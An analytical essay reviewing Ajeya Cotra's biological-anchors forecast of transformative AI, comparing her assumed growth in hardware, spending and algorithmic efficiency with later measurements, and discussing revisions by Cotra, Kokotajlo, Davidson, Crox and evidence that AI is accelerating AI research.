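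| METR's time horizon | Length of the tasks that the AI completes at a stated success rate | People's | METR measures it in tests |

The time a task takes a person can be very different from the subjective time it takes a model. Ord estimates that o3 wrote about a million tokens on tasks that take people an hour and a half. At three or four tokens per subjective second, that is about three days of the model's time. Neither figure is o3's effective horizon length, which also depends on all the single-token examples it learned from.

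Cotra's short-horizon anchor predicts that a brain-sized model could learn to transform the economy from examples lasting seconds or minutes, with about 10³¹ FLOP of training. Nobody has trained a model with anywhere near that much. Astral Codex Ten argues that METR's results rule out this anchor, because AI can already do most tasks that take people seconds and is not yet transformative. But the anchor's horizon is the length of the training examples, which may be shorter than the tasks the trained model can do. If AI that learned mainly from short examples can finish tasks lasting hours, that supports the anchor.

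## When was the computation expected to become affordable, and which inputs were wrong?

The anchors give training requirements for 2020, when nobody could have paid for most of them. At Cotra's price of 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, a training run at the lifetime anchor's median would have cost $100 billion, and one at the medium-horizon median about $300 quadrillion, more than 3,000 times the world's annual economic output. To get a date, Cotra had to forecast how fast computation would get cheaper, how much developers would spend on it, and how far better algorithms would lower the requirement. Her hardware forecast has held up fairly well, but algorithms have improved much faster than she assumed.

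### Cotra's growth assumptions

Cotra assumed that the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years, so each year a dollar would buy 1.32 times as much as the year before. According to Epoch AI, she expected the price to level off after falling by six orders of magnitude, which would take 50 years at that rate.

Cotra expected spending on the largest training run to rise quickly until 2025 and then double every two years, or grow by a factor of 1.41 a year. She capped the cost of a run at 1 per cent of the largest country's annual output, citing past megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project. For the United States in 2020, that was a little over $200 billion. If the largest run cost $1 billion in 2025, spending would reach the cap after about 15 years and could then grow only as fast as the economy.

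For algorithms, she chose a separate rate for each anchor and limited how far the requirement could fall by 2100.

| Anchor | Requirement halves every | Limit on the total reduction | Years to reach the limit at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 3.5 years | 100-fold | 23 |
| Short horizon | 3 years | 100-fold | 20 |
| Genome | 3 years | 1,000-fold | 30 |
| Medium horizon | 2 years | 1,000-fold | 20 |
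| Long horizon | 2 years | 10,000-fold | 27 |
| Evolution | 2 years | 100,000-fold | 33 |

The compute estimates for the higher anchors mostly have more room to fall, so the gap between the lifetime and evolution medians shrinks from 13 orders of magnitude in 2020 to 10 in 2100.

For an anchor whose requirement halves every two years, the three rates after 2025 multiply to:

**1.32 (hardware) × 1.41 (spending) × 1.41 (algorithms) ≈ 2.6 times a year**

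If the requirement halves every three years, the factor is 2.4 a year, and if it halves every 3.5 years, the factor is 2.3. All of these rates are around 0.4 orders of magnitude a year.

The table below applies Cotra's assumptions about hardware and algorithms to the medium-horizon median.

| Year | FLOP per dollar | Training requirement (FLOP) | Cost of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 10¹⁷ | 3 × 10³⁴ | $300 quadrillion |
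| 2030 | 1.6 × 10¹⁸ | 9 × 10³² | $590 trillion |
| 2040 | 2.6 × 10¹⁹ | 3 × 10³¹ | $1.2 trillion |
| 2050 | 4.1 × 10²⁰ | 3 × 10³¹ | $73 billion |

The requirement stops falling around 2040, when it reaches the 1,000-fold limit, but hardware keeps getting cheaper. The cost drops below 1 per cent of American output around 2045.

Cotra's full calculation used the whole spread of every anchor and gave a somewhat later median of 2052. She rounded it to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. The probability that somebody could afford the training was about 8 per cent by 2030, 47 per cent by 2050 and 78 per cent by 2100.

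The probability rises by 39 percentage points in the 20 years to 2050, but by only 31 in the next 50. By the middle of the century, spending has reached its ceiling and algorithms have made most of their possible gains. Only cheaper hardware and economic growth still raise the amount of computation that developers can afford, and hardware stops getting cheaper around 2070.

Cotra thought the chance of transformative AI by an early year such as 2030 was lower than these probabilities implied, because regulation or some other obstacle could delay a model that somebody could afford to train. For late years she thought the chance was higher, because by then researchers would probably have found approaches other than scaling up the algorithms of 2020.

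### Hardware and spending

Chips have improved slightly faster than Cotra assumed. Epoch AI estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips bought 49 per cent more performance each year from 2023 to 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 36 to 66 per cent. Cotra assumed 32 per cent, which is just below that range.

Three years is a short period for such a trend, though, and the improvement was uneven. Performance per dollar grew by only 6 per cent a year until mid-2024, then by roughly 100 per cent a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Epoch AI also uses the chips' peak speeds, which real training runs don't reach. If the three-year trend lasted ten years, a dollar would buy about three times as much computation as Cotra expected, which is a small difference for a forecast of this kind.

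Spending is harder to judge. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), last updated in November, reports that training costs are growing 3.5-fold a year. The 2024 version, *Machine Learning Trends*, reported growth of two- to threefold a year over the previous eight years. The newer figure is consistent with the growth in physical compute used to train frontier language models, which has been about fivefold a year since 2020. Multiplying 3.5 by 1.49, the yearly growth factor for compute per dollar, gives about 5.2.

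Cotra's rate of 1.41 applies only after 2025, and most of the measurements behind the 3.5 figure come from years when she also expected spending to rise rapidly. The gap between the two rates is therefore weak evidence that hers is too low. A better test is whether spending growth has slowed since 2025, and so far company budgets show no slowdown. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. These totals include experiments and the cost of serving customers, so they don't show how much went into any one training run.

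One reason to expect a slowdown is that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown only 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the largest training run keeps growing fivefold a year, its share of new chips must double every year. Developers can train for longer instead, which Cotra left out of her model, but they can't extend runs indefinitely. Epoch AI expects the present trends to continue through 2030, so Cotra may have been right to predict a slowdown but wrong about its timing.

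### The 44-fold gain on one image task

Cotra wrote that she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had spent less time on them than on any other main component of her forecast. Her main source was a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*.

Hernandez and Brown took six image-recognition models that had been among the best of their time between 2012 and 2019, and measured how much training compute each needed to match AlexNet's 2012 performance. The 2019 model, EfficientNet-B0, needed 44 times less than AlexNet. Over the seven years, the compute needed halved about every 16 months, so efficiency grew about 1.7-fold a year.

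Hernandez and Brown also reported that commercial programs for solving certain optimisation problems had halved their running time about every 13 months from 1996 to 2017, on the same hardware. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013) mostly covered tasks outside machine learning. Cotra did not examine it in detail, but Christiano, who knew its results, told her they were consistent with halving times of 13 to 36 months.

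Cotra then lengthened the halving time to between 2 and 3.5 years, because all this evidence came from narrow problems with clear benchmarks, which many researchers could work on directly. Nobody could work directly on reducing the compute needed for a transformative model, because nobody had trained one. Progress would have to come indirectly, for example through a design that reduced the compute needed to train language models and happened to help with transformative models too. Halving the requirement might also take separate advances in vision, language and the control of movement. She expected many readers to disagree about the size of the adjustment and thought some would reasonably adjust in the other direction.

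Cotra's reasoning was sensible, but algorithms for language models improved much faster than even her unadjusted figure implied. If the compute needed for a given result halves every two years, as she assumed, algorithms become 8 times more efficient from 2020 to 2026. At the unadjusted rate of halving every 16 months, they become about 23 times more efficient. At threefold a year, a common estimate for language models, they become 729 times more efficient. Her adjustment accounts for only about a quarter of the difference between 8 and 729, measured in orders of magnitude, and the rest comes from using AlexNet as the guide.

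Astral Codex Ten, the blog of the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, explains this by pointing to later research, which found that the apparent speed of algorithmic progress can vary tenfold with the difficulty of the task. Researchers had already found most of the easy improvements for a task like AlexNet's, while the most advanced models still had a lot of room to improve.

### Later estimates

Several later estimates for language models are close to threefold a year, although they don't all measure the same thing. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that progress in language models was equivalent to doubling compute every 5 to 14 months, or 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) quotes Epoch's central estimate, that the training compute needed halves about every eight months. It also quotes a guess of "maybe ~4x/year" by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of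 Anthropic.

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) instead used prices, and found that the price of reaching a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering had fallen five- to tenfold a year, partly because of cheaper hardware and competition between companies. They then looked only at openly available models, to reduce the effect of competition, and divided out the fall in hardware prices, which left a fall of about threefold a year. But this figure measures the efficiency of running a finished model. A developer can make a model cheaper to run by training a small one for longer, as Meta did with Llama 3 8B, but this raises the training compute. The agreement with Epoch AI's figure is therefore weaker evidence than it seems.

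*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by Ho and colleagues, gives a higher estimate, about sixfold a year. It combines results from many benchmarks into a single scale of ability. Epoch AI explains that a statistical analysis of the leading models on such a scale can estimate how much of the improvement came from additional training compute, and attribute the rest to better software. The software share could also include anything else that raised the scores, such as training aimed at the kinds of question in the benchmarks.

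Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, ran a small, direct experiment. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published method for building and training a language model and a public collection of training text. They trained models on different combinations of these, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data had made training 12 times more efficient, and better methods had made it 3.7 times more efficient. If the two effects multiply, the total gain is about 44-fold in six years, which happens to match the gain Hernandez and Brown found over seven years.

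| Estimate | What it measures | Efficiency gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Training compute needed to match an image model from 2012 | 1.7-fold |
| Patel and Han | Training compute for small language models built from public methods and data | About 1.9-fold |
| Epoch AI | Training compute for language models | 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Price of running openly available models, without hardware gains | About 3-fold |
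| Amodei | His own guess | About 4-fold |
| Ho and colleagues | Improvement on many benchmarks that compute does not explain | About 6-fold |

Only the two lowest estimates are near the 1.2-fold to 1.4-fold that Cotra assumed. Patel and Han had no access to the leading companies' private methods and data, and their models used ten million times less compute than a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, so their result is weak evidence about the largest models.

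### Fewer than 10²⁶ operations

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and the first author of the 2020 study of scaling laws, wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress had dominated the recent growth in what models can do (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with under 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that were among the most capable anywhere. Public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

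Meta had used 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train Llama 3.1 405B two years earlier. A Claude model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP would have used less than three times as much, whereas fivefold annual growth would have meant 25 times as much. Claude models of 2026 can do far more than Llama 3.1 could, and such a small increase in compute can't explain much of that difference.

In a discussion started by backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, Vladimir Nesov points out that "most" is consistent with the largest Claude models, such as Fable, being above the line. The figure includes training after the next-token stage, so Anthropic has not lowered it by moving computation into that later training.

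Other companies may also need more compute for the same result. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said on social media that the company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors but can't see their figures, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026). Laboratories usually keep these numbers secret. The largest training run that Epoch AI lists is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

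### Alexander's verdict

Alexander reviewed Cotra's report on his blog in February 2026. He thought she had been right about most of the difficult things, including that AI would improve mainly through growth in effective compute, and steadily enough to measure. But he thought her date was about twenty years too late, chiefly because she had expected algorithms to become about 30 per cent more efficient each year, when they had become three times as efficient each year.

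Alexander writes that Cotra expected AI to get 3.6 times better every year, but that it actually got 10.7 times better. The 10.7 figure is the product of 3.6-fold growth in physical compute and threefold growth in efficiency. The 3.6 figure for Cotra's expectation looks like a mistake, because her assumed growth rates after 2025 multiply to between 2.3 and 2.6, and 3.6 is also the figure Alexander gives for the measured growth of physical compute alone.

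The correction makes Cotra's error larger. Effective compute would take 18 years to rise by ten orders of magnitude at 3.6-fold growth a year, 24 to 28 years at the rates Cotra actually used, and just under 10 years at 10.7-fold growth.

Epoch AI's newer measurements of physical compute widen the difference again.

| Input | Cotra's growth per year after 2025 | Measured growth per year |
|---|---|---|
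| Computation per dollar | 1.32-fold | 1.49-fold since 2023 |
| Spending on a training run | 1.41-fold | 3.5-fold |
| Physical training compute | 1.87-fold | 5-fold since 2020 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.22-fold to 1.41-fold | About 3-fold to 6-fold |
| Effective compute | 2.3-fold to 2.6-fold | About 15-fold to 30-fold |

The last row multiplies physical compute by the estimates of algorithmic efficiency, so it is subject to the uncertainty in both. It also compares her forecast for the years after 2025 with measurements mostly from before then. Alexander's view that she was close on spending is fair for the years up to 2025. But if training costs keep growing 3.5-fold a year, her growth rate for spending will be too low by a factor of 2.5 every year. That error is at least as large as her error on algorithms if algorithmic efficiency actually grows threefold a year. Algorithms were her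 largest miss up to 2025, but they will remain so only if spending growth slows or the higher estimates of algorithmic progress are right.

Alexander also asked why Cotra had not noticed how much depended on this input. He credits the blogger nostalgebraist with seeing that an elaborate forecast could rest on one or two numbers, and with warning readers that the evidence for algorithmic progress was thin. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, had made the related criticism that Cotra used broad distributions for the training requirement but single values for the rates at which prices fall and algorithms improve. If she had treated those rates as uncertain too, she would have given more probability to early dates. She gave less than a 10 per cent chance to dates as early as the median forecast at the time Alexander was writing.

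Hobbhahn's criticism seems arithmetically right, since a small change in a growth rate compounds over decades. Alexander's "twenty years too late" is less certain, because he compared Cotra's date with what forecasters expected in 2026, when transformative AI had not yet arrived. We can use measurements to show that her inputs were wrong, but we can't yet tell how many years off her date was.

### What a model trained in 2026 is worth in 2020 terms

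To compare a newer model with Cotra's anchors, a forecaster has to convert its training compute into effective compute, with 2020 as the base year. For a model trained in 2026 with 10²⁶ FLOP, six years of threefold gains give:

**10²⁶ × 3⁶ = 10²⁶ × 729 ≈ 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP**

With sixfold gains, the result is:

**10²⁶ × 6⁶ = 10²⁶ × 46,656 ≈ 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP**

Both figures fall between the lifetime anchor's median of 10²⁸ and the short-horizon median of 10³¹. The short-horizon median is about 140 times the lower figure and about twice the higher one. The medium-horizon median, 3 × 10³⁴, is 400,000 times the lower figure and 6,000 times the higher one.

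World economic growth is far below 30 per cent a year, so passing the lifetime anchor's median has not been enough to produce transformative AI. This is only weak evidence against the anchor, because its very wide distribution put half the probability above 10²⁸ FLOP.

The conversion is uncertain partly because differences in the growth rate compound. The two annual growth rates differ by a factor of two, so after six years the results differ by a factor of 64. Nobody has measured the rate precisely enough to choose between them.

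The results also fit badly with the limits Cotra set. A 729-fold gain is more than seven times what she allowed for the short-horizon anchor by 2100, and most of what she allowed for the medium-horizon anchor. A 46,656-fold gain exceeds every limit except the one for evolution. She may have set the limits too low. It is also possible that much of the measured progress makes models better at what researchers test without lowering the requirement for transformative AI by the same factor. That possibility was her original reason for adjusting the rate.

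Most of the gain in Patel and Han's experiment came from better data. Cotra's 2020 requirement already assumes good data, so multiplying by the full gain may count some of the improvement twice.

The conversion also treats an efficiency gain as the same at every scale. It implies that a developer could have matched a 2026 model by using 2020 methods and 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP or more, which nobody has tried. Davidson (2026) notes in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many algorithmic improvements help more in larger training runs.

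Finally, some of the recent progress has little to do with how efficiently a model learns to predict text. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives an example from Kaplan's data. Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 had almost the same loss after next-token training, but they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's own index of ability because the company had improved the reinforcement learning that followed. A conversion based on loss would treat the three as equal. Conversely, METR estimates that OpenAI's loss has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025, while measures of what the models can do have not sped up to match.

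## How far does the date move when the inputs or the model change?

Cotra released a spreadsheet with her report so readers could replace her numbers with their own. She later changed some herself, and Daniel Kokotajlo changed more. Tom Davidson, then also at Open Philanthropy, extended the calculation to include AI that helps develop AI. John Crox put newer measurements into Davidson's model in 2025.

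In Cotra's original 2020 report, conservative inputs gave a median date of 2090 for transformative AI and aggressive inputs gave 2040, according to *Red Teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI Timelines*. The chance of transformative AI by 2036 was 2 per cent with the conservative inputs and 45 per cent with the aggressive ones.

| Forecast | Main change | Central date |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020, conservative | Cautious inputs | 2090 |
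| Cotra, 2020, best guess | None | 2050 |
| Cotra, 2020, aggressive | Optimistic inputs | 2040 |
| Cotra, 2022 | Lower bar for "transformative", shorter training examples, cheaper computation | 2040 |
| Kokotajlo | His own value for every input in Cotra's spreadsheet | About 2030 |
| Davidson, 2023 | AI speeds up AI research | 2043 |
| Crox, 2025 | Davidson's model with faster growth and a lower training requirement | About 2030 (scenarios from 2026 to 2035) |

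These dates are not all for the same event. Davidson and Crox forecast when AI could do all the work people are now paid for, while Cotra decided in 2022 that AI able to do most AI research would be enough to count as transformative.

### One input at a time

Most of these forecasts change several things at once, so it is hard to tell which change moved the date. A simplified version of Cotra's calculation makes the effect of each change easier to see. It uses only her medium-horizon median of 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP and her growth rates. Spending on the largest run is $1 billion in 2025 and can rise to at most 1 per cent of American output, which grows 2 per cent a year. With these inputs, somebody can first afford the training in about 2045.

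| Change | Year the training becomes affordable |
|---|---|
| None | 2045 |
| Algorithms improve threefold a year, up to Cotra's 1,000-fold limit | 2045 |
| Spending grows 3.5-fold a year, up to Cotra's ceiling | 2045 |
| Computation is nearly ten times cheaper from the start | 2040 |
| The training requirement is 1,000 times lower | 2035 |
| Algorithms improve threefold a year without limit | 2032 |
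| Algorithms, spending and hardware all improve at measured rates, with no limit on algorithms | 2030 |
| Cotra's assumptions, but chips stop getting cheaper in 2025 | Not this century |

Faster algorithmic progress makes no difference here unless the limit on total progress is also removed. Cotra allowed a 1,000-fold improvement, which algorithms reach by 2040 at her own rate. Reaching it sooner doesn't help if the training is still unaffordable until 2045. Likewise, faster growth in spending makes no difference unless the spending ceiling is removed. For the short-horizon anchor, threefold annual progress in algorithms with her 100-fold limit brings the date forward by less than two years. Astral Codex Ten says that correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought Cotra's forecast very close to current ones, but that is right only if the correction removes the limits as well as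 raising the rate.

The 2030 date also depends on a developer spending about $250 billion on one training run by then. If spending grows at Cotra's slower rate, the date moves to 2032.

The last row of the table is relevant to a criticism by the blogger nostalgebraist, who thought Cotra's model added little to the assumption that Moore's law would continue. Moore's law is the long-running trend of packing more transistors onto a chip, which makes computation cheaper. If it continues long enough, somebody can eventually afford even the compute that the evolution anchor requires. Scott Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten that he never quite understood the objection, since every forecast has background assumptions, such as that no meteor hits the Earth.

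But nostalgebraist was right that in the 2020 model, almost everything depends on cheaper chips once algorithms and spending have reached their limits. This dependence matters less than it seemed to, because algorithms have improved much faster than Cotra assumed. With the measured rates for algorithms and spending, and no limit on algorithms, the date is still about 2031 even if chips stop getting cheaper in 2025.

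Events have supported Marius Hobbhahn's objection to fixed growth rates more directly. Effective compute grows by ten orders of magnitude in nine years at 12-fold a year, and in about 25 years at Cotra's rates. A forecaster who had given the faster rate a one-in-four chance would have put substantial probability on dates that Cotra's calculation made unlikely.

Cotra treated the anchors as rival hypotheses and averaged their probabilities, which may be another weakness. This hardly affects the middle of the forecast, because the high and low anchors roughly cancel out. Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten could not tell whether they cancel out by good design or luck.

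The averaging matters more for early dates. On Cotra's growth rates, a developer could afford more training compute by 2030 than the lifetime anchor's median requirement. That anchor has a 5 per cent weight, so it contributes more than 2.5 percentage points of the 8 per cent probability of transformative AI by 2030. Dropping it as implausible would leave the median date near 2050 but cut the 2030 probability by nearly a third.

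### Cotra changes her mind

In her 2022 *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra moved her median from 2050 to about 2040. She gave a 15 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2030, 35 per cent by 2036 and 60 per cent by 2050. She listed her reasons for an earlier date and some weaker reasons for a later one.

| Reason | Effect |
|---|---|
| Automating most machine-learning research would be enough to transform the world soon afterwards | Earlier: a smaller model and shorter training examples might do |
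| The first transformative models may not need to learn new skills as efficiently as people | Earlier: more weight on short horizons |
| A language model scaled up to roughly the size of a brain deserves its own anchor | Earlier: each example lasts about 1 subjective second, compared with about 32 for the short horizon |
| Profitable AI attracts research money, and AI can do some of the research | Earlier: hardware and algorithms improve faster than past trends |
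| Larger models kept getting better | Earlier: slightly more confidence that scaling up will work |
| Scores on some benchmarks rose faster than forecasters had expected | Earlier, by an amount she was unsure of |
| Computation in 2020 was nearly ten times cheaper than she had assumed | Earlier: every dollar buys nearly ten times as much |
| Training data should grow in proportion to model size | Later: a brain-sized model needs more data |
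| Companies had found few profitable uses for language models | Later: useful AI may be harder to build than it looks |

Cotra did not say how many years each reason accounted for. In the simplified calculation, the cheaper computation makes the date five years earlier. Cutting the examples from 32 seconds to one second makes the short-horizon date about four years earlier.

Her most important reason was a change in what she was forecasting. It had been AI that could do almost everything a remote worker does, especially scientific research. Now she thought AI that could develop better AI would lead to transformative change nearly as fast. Suppose people would need ten more years to build an AI scientist. If they first build AI that makes their own work ten times faster, they would need only one more year after that. AI research also seemed easier to automate with short training examples,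 partly because code records most of the reasoning behind it.

A commenter doubted that researchers' labour was holding AI back by nearly that much. The commenter argued that recent records on tests of mathematics and general knowledge had come from fairly simple techniques and enormous amounts of compute, and that taking people out of the process would not make the computers faster.

Other readers noticed that Cotra's probabilities implied almost a 4 per cent chance of transformative AI in each year from 2036 to 2040, but only 1 per cent a year in the decade after. She replied that spending on training was rising quickly because it had started low, and that developers would find it hard to keep raising their budgets that fast if transformative AI hadn't arrived by the 2040s or 2050s. She accepted that her estimate of a 10 per cent chance by about 2026 looked a bit high.

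When Cotra moved her date by ten years, none of her changes simply raised the rate of algorithmic progress, as a reader of Astral Codex Ten pointed out. That correction later looked like the most necessary one. A commenter on the 2022 update had asked her about it, having heard that newer data showed efficiency doubling about once a year.

Cotra now works at METR and expects much faster progress than she did in 2022. In March 2026, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), she wrote that the software engineering forecasts she had made in January already looked much too conservative. By November she was concerned that AI was speeding up its own development. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), she estimates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. This estimate is conditional, so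 it can't be compared directly with her medians of 2050 and 2040.

### The same spreadsheet, a different date

Kokotajlo went through Cotra's spreadsheet, set each input to the value he thought most accurate, and remembers getting a median of about 2030. He thought so highly of her framework that he wanted everyone's forecast to be a variation on it. He compared it to a climate model, which he considered a better basis for prediction than extending a graph of past temperatures.

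Eliezer Yudkowsky thought Kokotajlo's result counted against the method. He argued that if biological anchors can produce 2030 as easily as 2050, forecasters should admit that they start with an intuition and then look for inputs that agree with it. Kokotajlo answered that working with the model had changed his own intuition, though he found it hard to be sure which had come first. He agreed that people tend to fit models to what they already believe, and said intuition still played a central part in his forecasts.

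In 2023, Astral Codex Ten raised a similar worry about Davidson's forecast. A model can end up matching prevailing opinion without anyone cheating, because forecasters reconsider their inputs when the answer seems strange but not when it seems reasonable. Cotra also described social pressures on her own numbers. A large change would make her earlier forecast look worse, while most people around her already believed in early dates.

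The inputs are so uncertain that the final date can't be strong evidence, as Yudkowsky argues. Writing the inputs down still let other people find the wrong ones, which they couldn't have done with a bare intuition of 2050. Hobbhahn thought in 2022 that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra had assumed, and later measurements supported this. But no measurement has yet shown whether Cotra's or Kokotajlo's figure for the training requirement is more accurate.

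### Davidson's model: AI that speeds up AI research

In Cotra's 2020 calculation, hardware and algorithms improve at rates she chose in advance, no matter how capable AI becomes. Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) makes those rates depend on how much research is done and lets AI do some of that research.

The model still starts from the compute needed to train AI that could do every cognitive task people are paid for. Davidson's best guess was 10³⁶ FLOP with 2022 algorithms. Less capable AI could do some of those tasks, so he also had to estimate how much less compute it would take. His **effective FLOP gap** is the effective compute needed to train AI that can do 100 per cent of the tasks, divided by the amount needed for AI that can do 20 per cent, with tasks weighted by their economic value.

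Astral Codex Ten describes how Davidson estimated the gap in training compute between AI that can do 20 per cent of tasks and AI that can do all of them. The brains of more and less able people differ in size by much less than a factor of ten, which suggests a small gap if less able people can do a fifth of all jobs. But going from GPT-3 to GPT-4 took about two orders of magnitude more compute and seemed a smaller improvement than going from 20 to 100 per cent of tasks, which suggests a larger gap. Davidson put the gap at one to nine orders of magnitude, most likely around four.

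The simulation then goes forward in time:

1. Investment, cheaper chips and better algorithms increase the effective compute of the largest training run.
2. The largest run determines what share of tasks AI can do, and AI takes over those tasks if there is enough computation to run it.
3. At about 6 per cent of tasks, investors "wake up" and spending starts to grow much faster.
4. AI does a growing share of the research on chips and algorithms, so effective compute grows faster still, and the cycle repeats.

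The last step can be very powerful because training a model takes far more computation than running it. In one of Davidson's examples, 20,000 researchers currently take two years to double the efficiency of AI software, or 40,000 researcher-years. Each doubling is harder than the last, so he assumes that by the time AI matches people it will take 100 times as much work, or four million researcher-years. A developer who has just spent four months on a training run of 10³² FLOP has computers that can do about 10²⁵ FLOP/s. If one copy of the AI needs 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, then a tenth of those computers can run this many:

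**10²⁴ FLOP/s / 10¹⁶ FLOP/s per copy = 10⁸ copies**

A hundred million artificial researchers would do four million researcher-years of work in about two weeks. Davidson rounded this up to a month.

That assumes the copies never have to wait for anything. But experiments need computers, and new chips need factories. To represent such bottlenecks, Davidson used a standard formula from economics. With two equally weighted inputs, labour L and equipment K, it is:

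**output = (½ × L^ρ + ½ × K^ρ)^(1/ρ)**

The number ρ (rho) determines how well one input can replace the other. As ρ approaches 0, output approaches the square root of L × K, so increasing labour a hundred million times with the same equipment multiplies output by 10,000. At −0.5, the value Davidson took from comparable cases in economics, the same increase multiplies output by slightly less than four. In his full model, output can rise further because AI takes over more and more tasks and the supply of computers keeps growing.

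Davidson set a range of values for each of 16 main inputs and about 50 minor ones, then ran the simulation many times with values drawn from those ranges. The median date was 2043, nine years earlier than the unrounded 2052 in Cotra's original calculation. AI took about three years to go from being able to do 20 per cent of tasks to being able to do all of them, and he expected superintelligence within another year.

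Astral Codex Ten noted that this forecast was slightly later than Cotra's revised date of 2040. Davidson's model adds a reason for AI to arrive sooner, so someone who accepts both the model and Cotra's 2022 changes should expect a date before 2040.

Changing the training requirement moved the date a lot, but most other changes left the sudden acceleration in place. It disappeared only when a user assumed severe bottlenecks, assumed that extra researchers add almost nothing once there are many of them, or chose Davidson's "conservative" settings.

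Some results came from how he wrote the program. The code calculates the compute needed for every share of tasks from just two numbers, the full requirement and the gap. If a user raises the compute needed to automate the hardest tasks 1,000-fold and leaves the 20 per cent level unchanged, the code lowers the compute needed for the easiest tasks. AI that can do 5 per cent of tasks then needs about 300 times less compute than AI that can do 20 per cent, compared with 27 times less before, and the investors' awakening comes two and a half years earlier. There is no reason to believe that the easiest real-world tasks need less compute when the hardest need more, so the model is a poor guide to when AI will be able to do the first few per cent of tasks.

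### The 2025 update

Crox made two changes to Davidson's model. He first replaced its growth rates with Epoch AI's measurements, which raised the growth of effective compute from about 2.5-fold to about 12-fold a year. This change alone moved the date of full automation from about 2040, the model's original result with best-guess inputs, to late 2034.

He also lowered the training requirement, basing it on what AI could already do. He guessed that the best models of 2024 could automate about 2.5 per cent of AI research tasks and estimated their effective compute at about 10²⁷ FLOP. If going from 1 per cent to 100 per cent automation takes six orders of magnitude more effective compute, as Davidson thought, full automation needs about 2 × 10³² FLOP, which is 5,000 times less than Davidson's figure. This change alone gave a date of 2032.

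Together the two changes gave late 2028. Crox then considered a range of scenarios, some with slower growth, and put his average at 2030.

The second change moved the date further than the first, although the evidence for it was weaker. Crox supported his 2.5 per cent with tests of AI on research tasks but had no direct measurement. The requirement depends much less on the exact starting share than on how much more compute it takes to get from there to 100 per cent. Starting from 1 per cent raises the requirement only to about 5 × 10³² FLOP. In his conservative scenario, going from the starting share to 100 per cent takes eight orders of magnitude more compute, which puts the requirement near 10³⁵ FLOP and full automation in the mid-2030s.

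His aggressive scenario had AI doing all tasks by the end of 2026. Less than a month remains, so that date is almost certainly too early.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

In Crox's central scenario, AI's help barely changes the pace of progress in 2026 and 2027. Progress speeds up sharply in 2028, when AI does more than 80 per cent of the research. The evidence from 2026 is mixed, but some of it suggests that AI began to speed up progress sooner.

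METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed study of one company. Over 11 weeks, METR examined internal test results, staffing and training compute, and interviewed about 15 employees. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that growth in training compute did not explain the change. It tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

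The estimate is rough. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

Progress can also speed up for reasons other than AI's help with research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of ability by April, but attributed it to reasoning models, a new way of training and using AI. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, thought AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress much. METR thinks other factors contributed more than AI's help to the acceleration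 in late 2025.

Kokotajlo and his colleagues at AI Futures Project changed their forecasts mainly because of METR's study. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took the study to mean that AI's help alone made progress 1.7 times faster. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of a speedup that large by November below 4 per cent. Kokotajlo had given even odds that, before 2029, a company would do better with only AI researchers than with the world's best human researchers working without AI. He and his colleagues now expect that to happen in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

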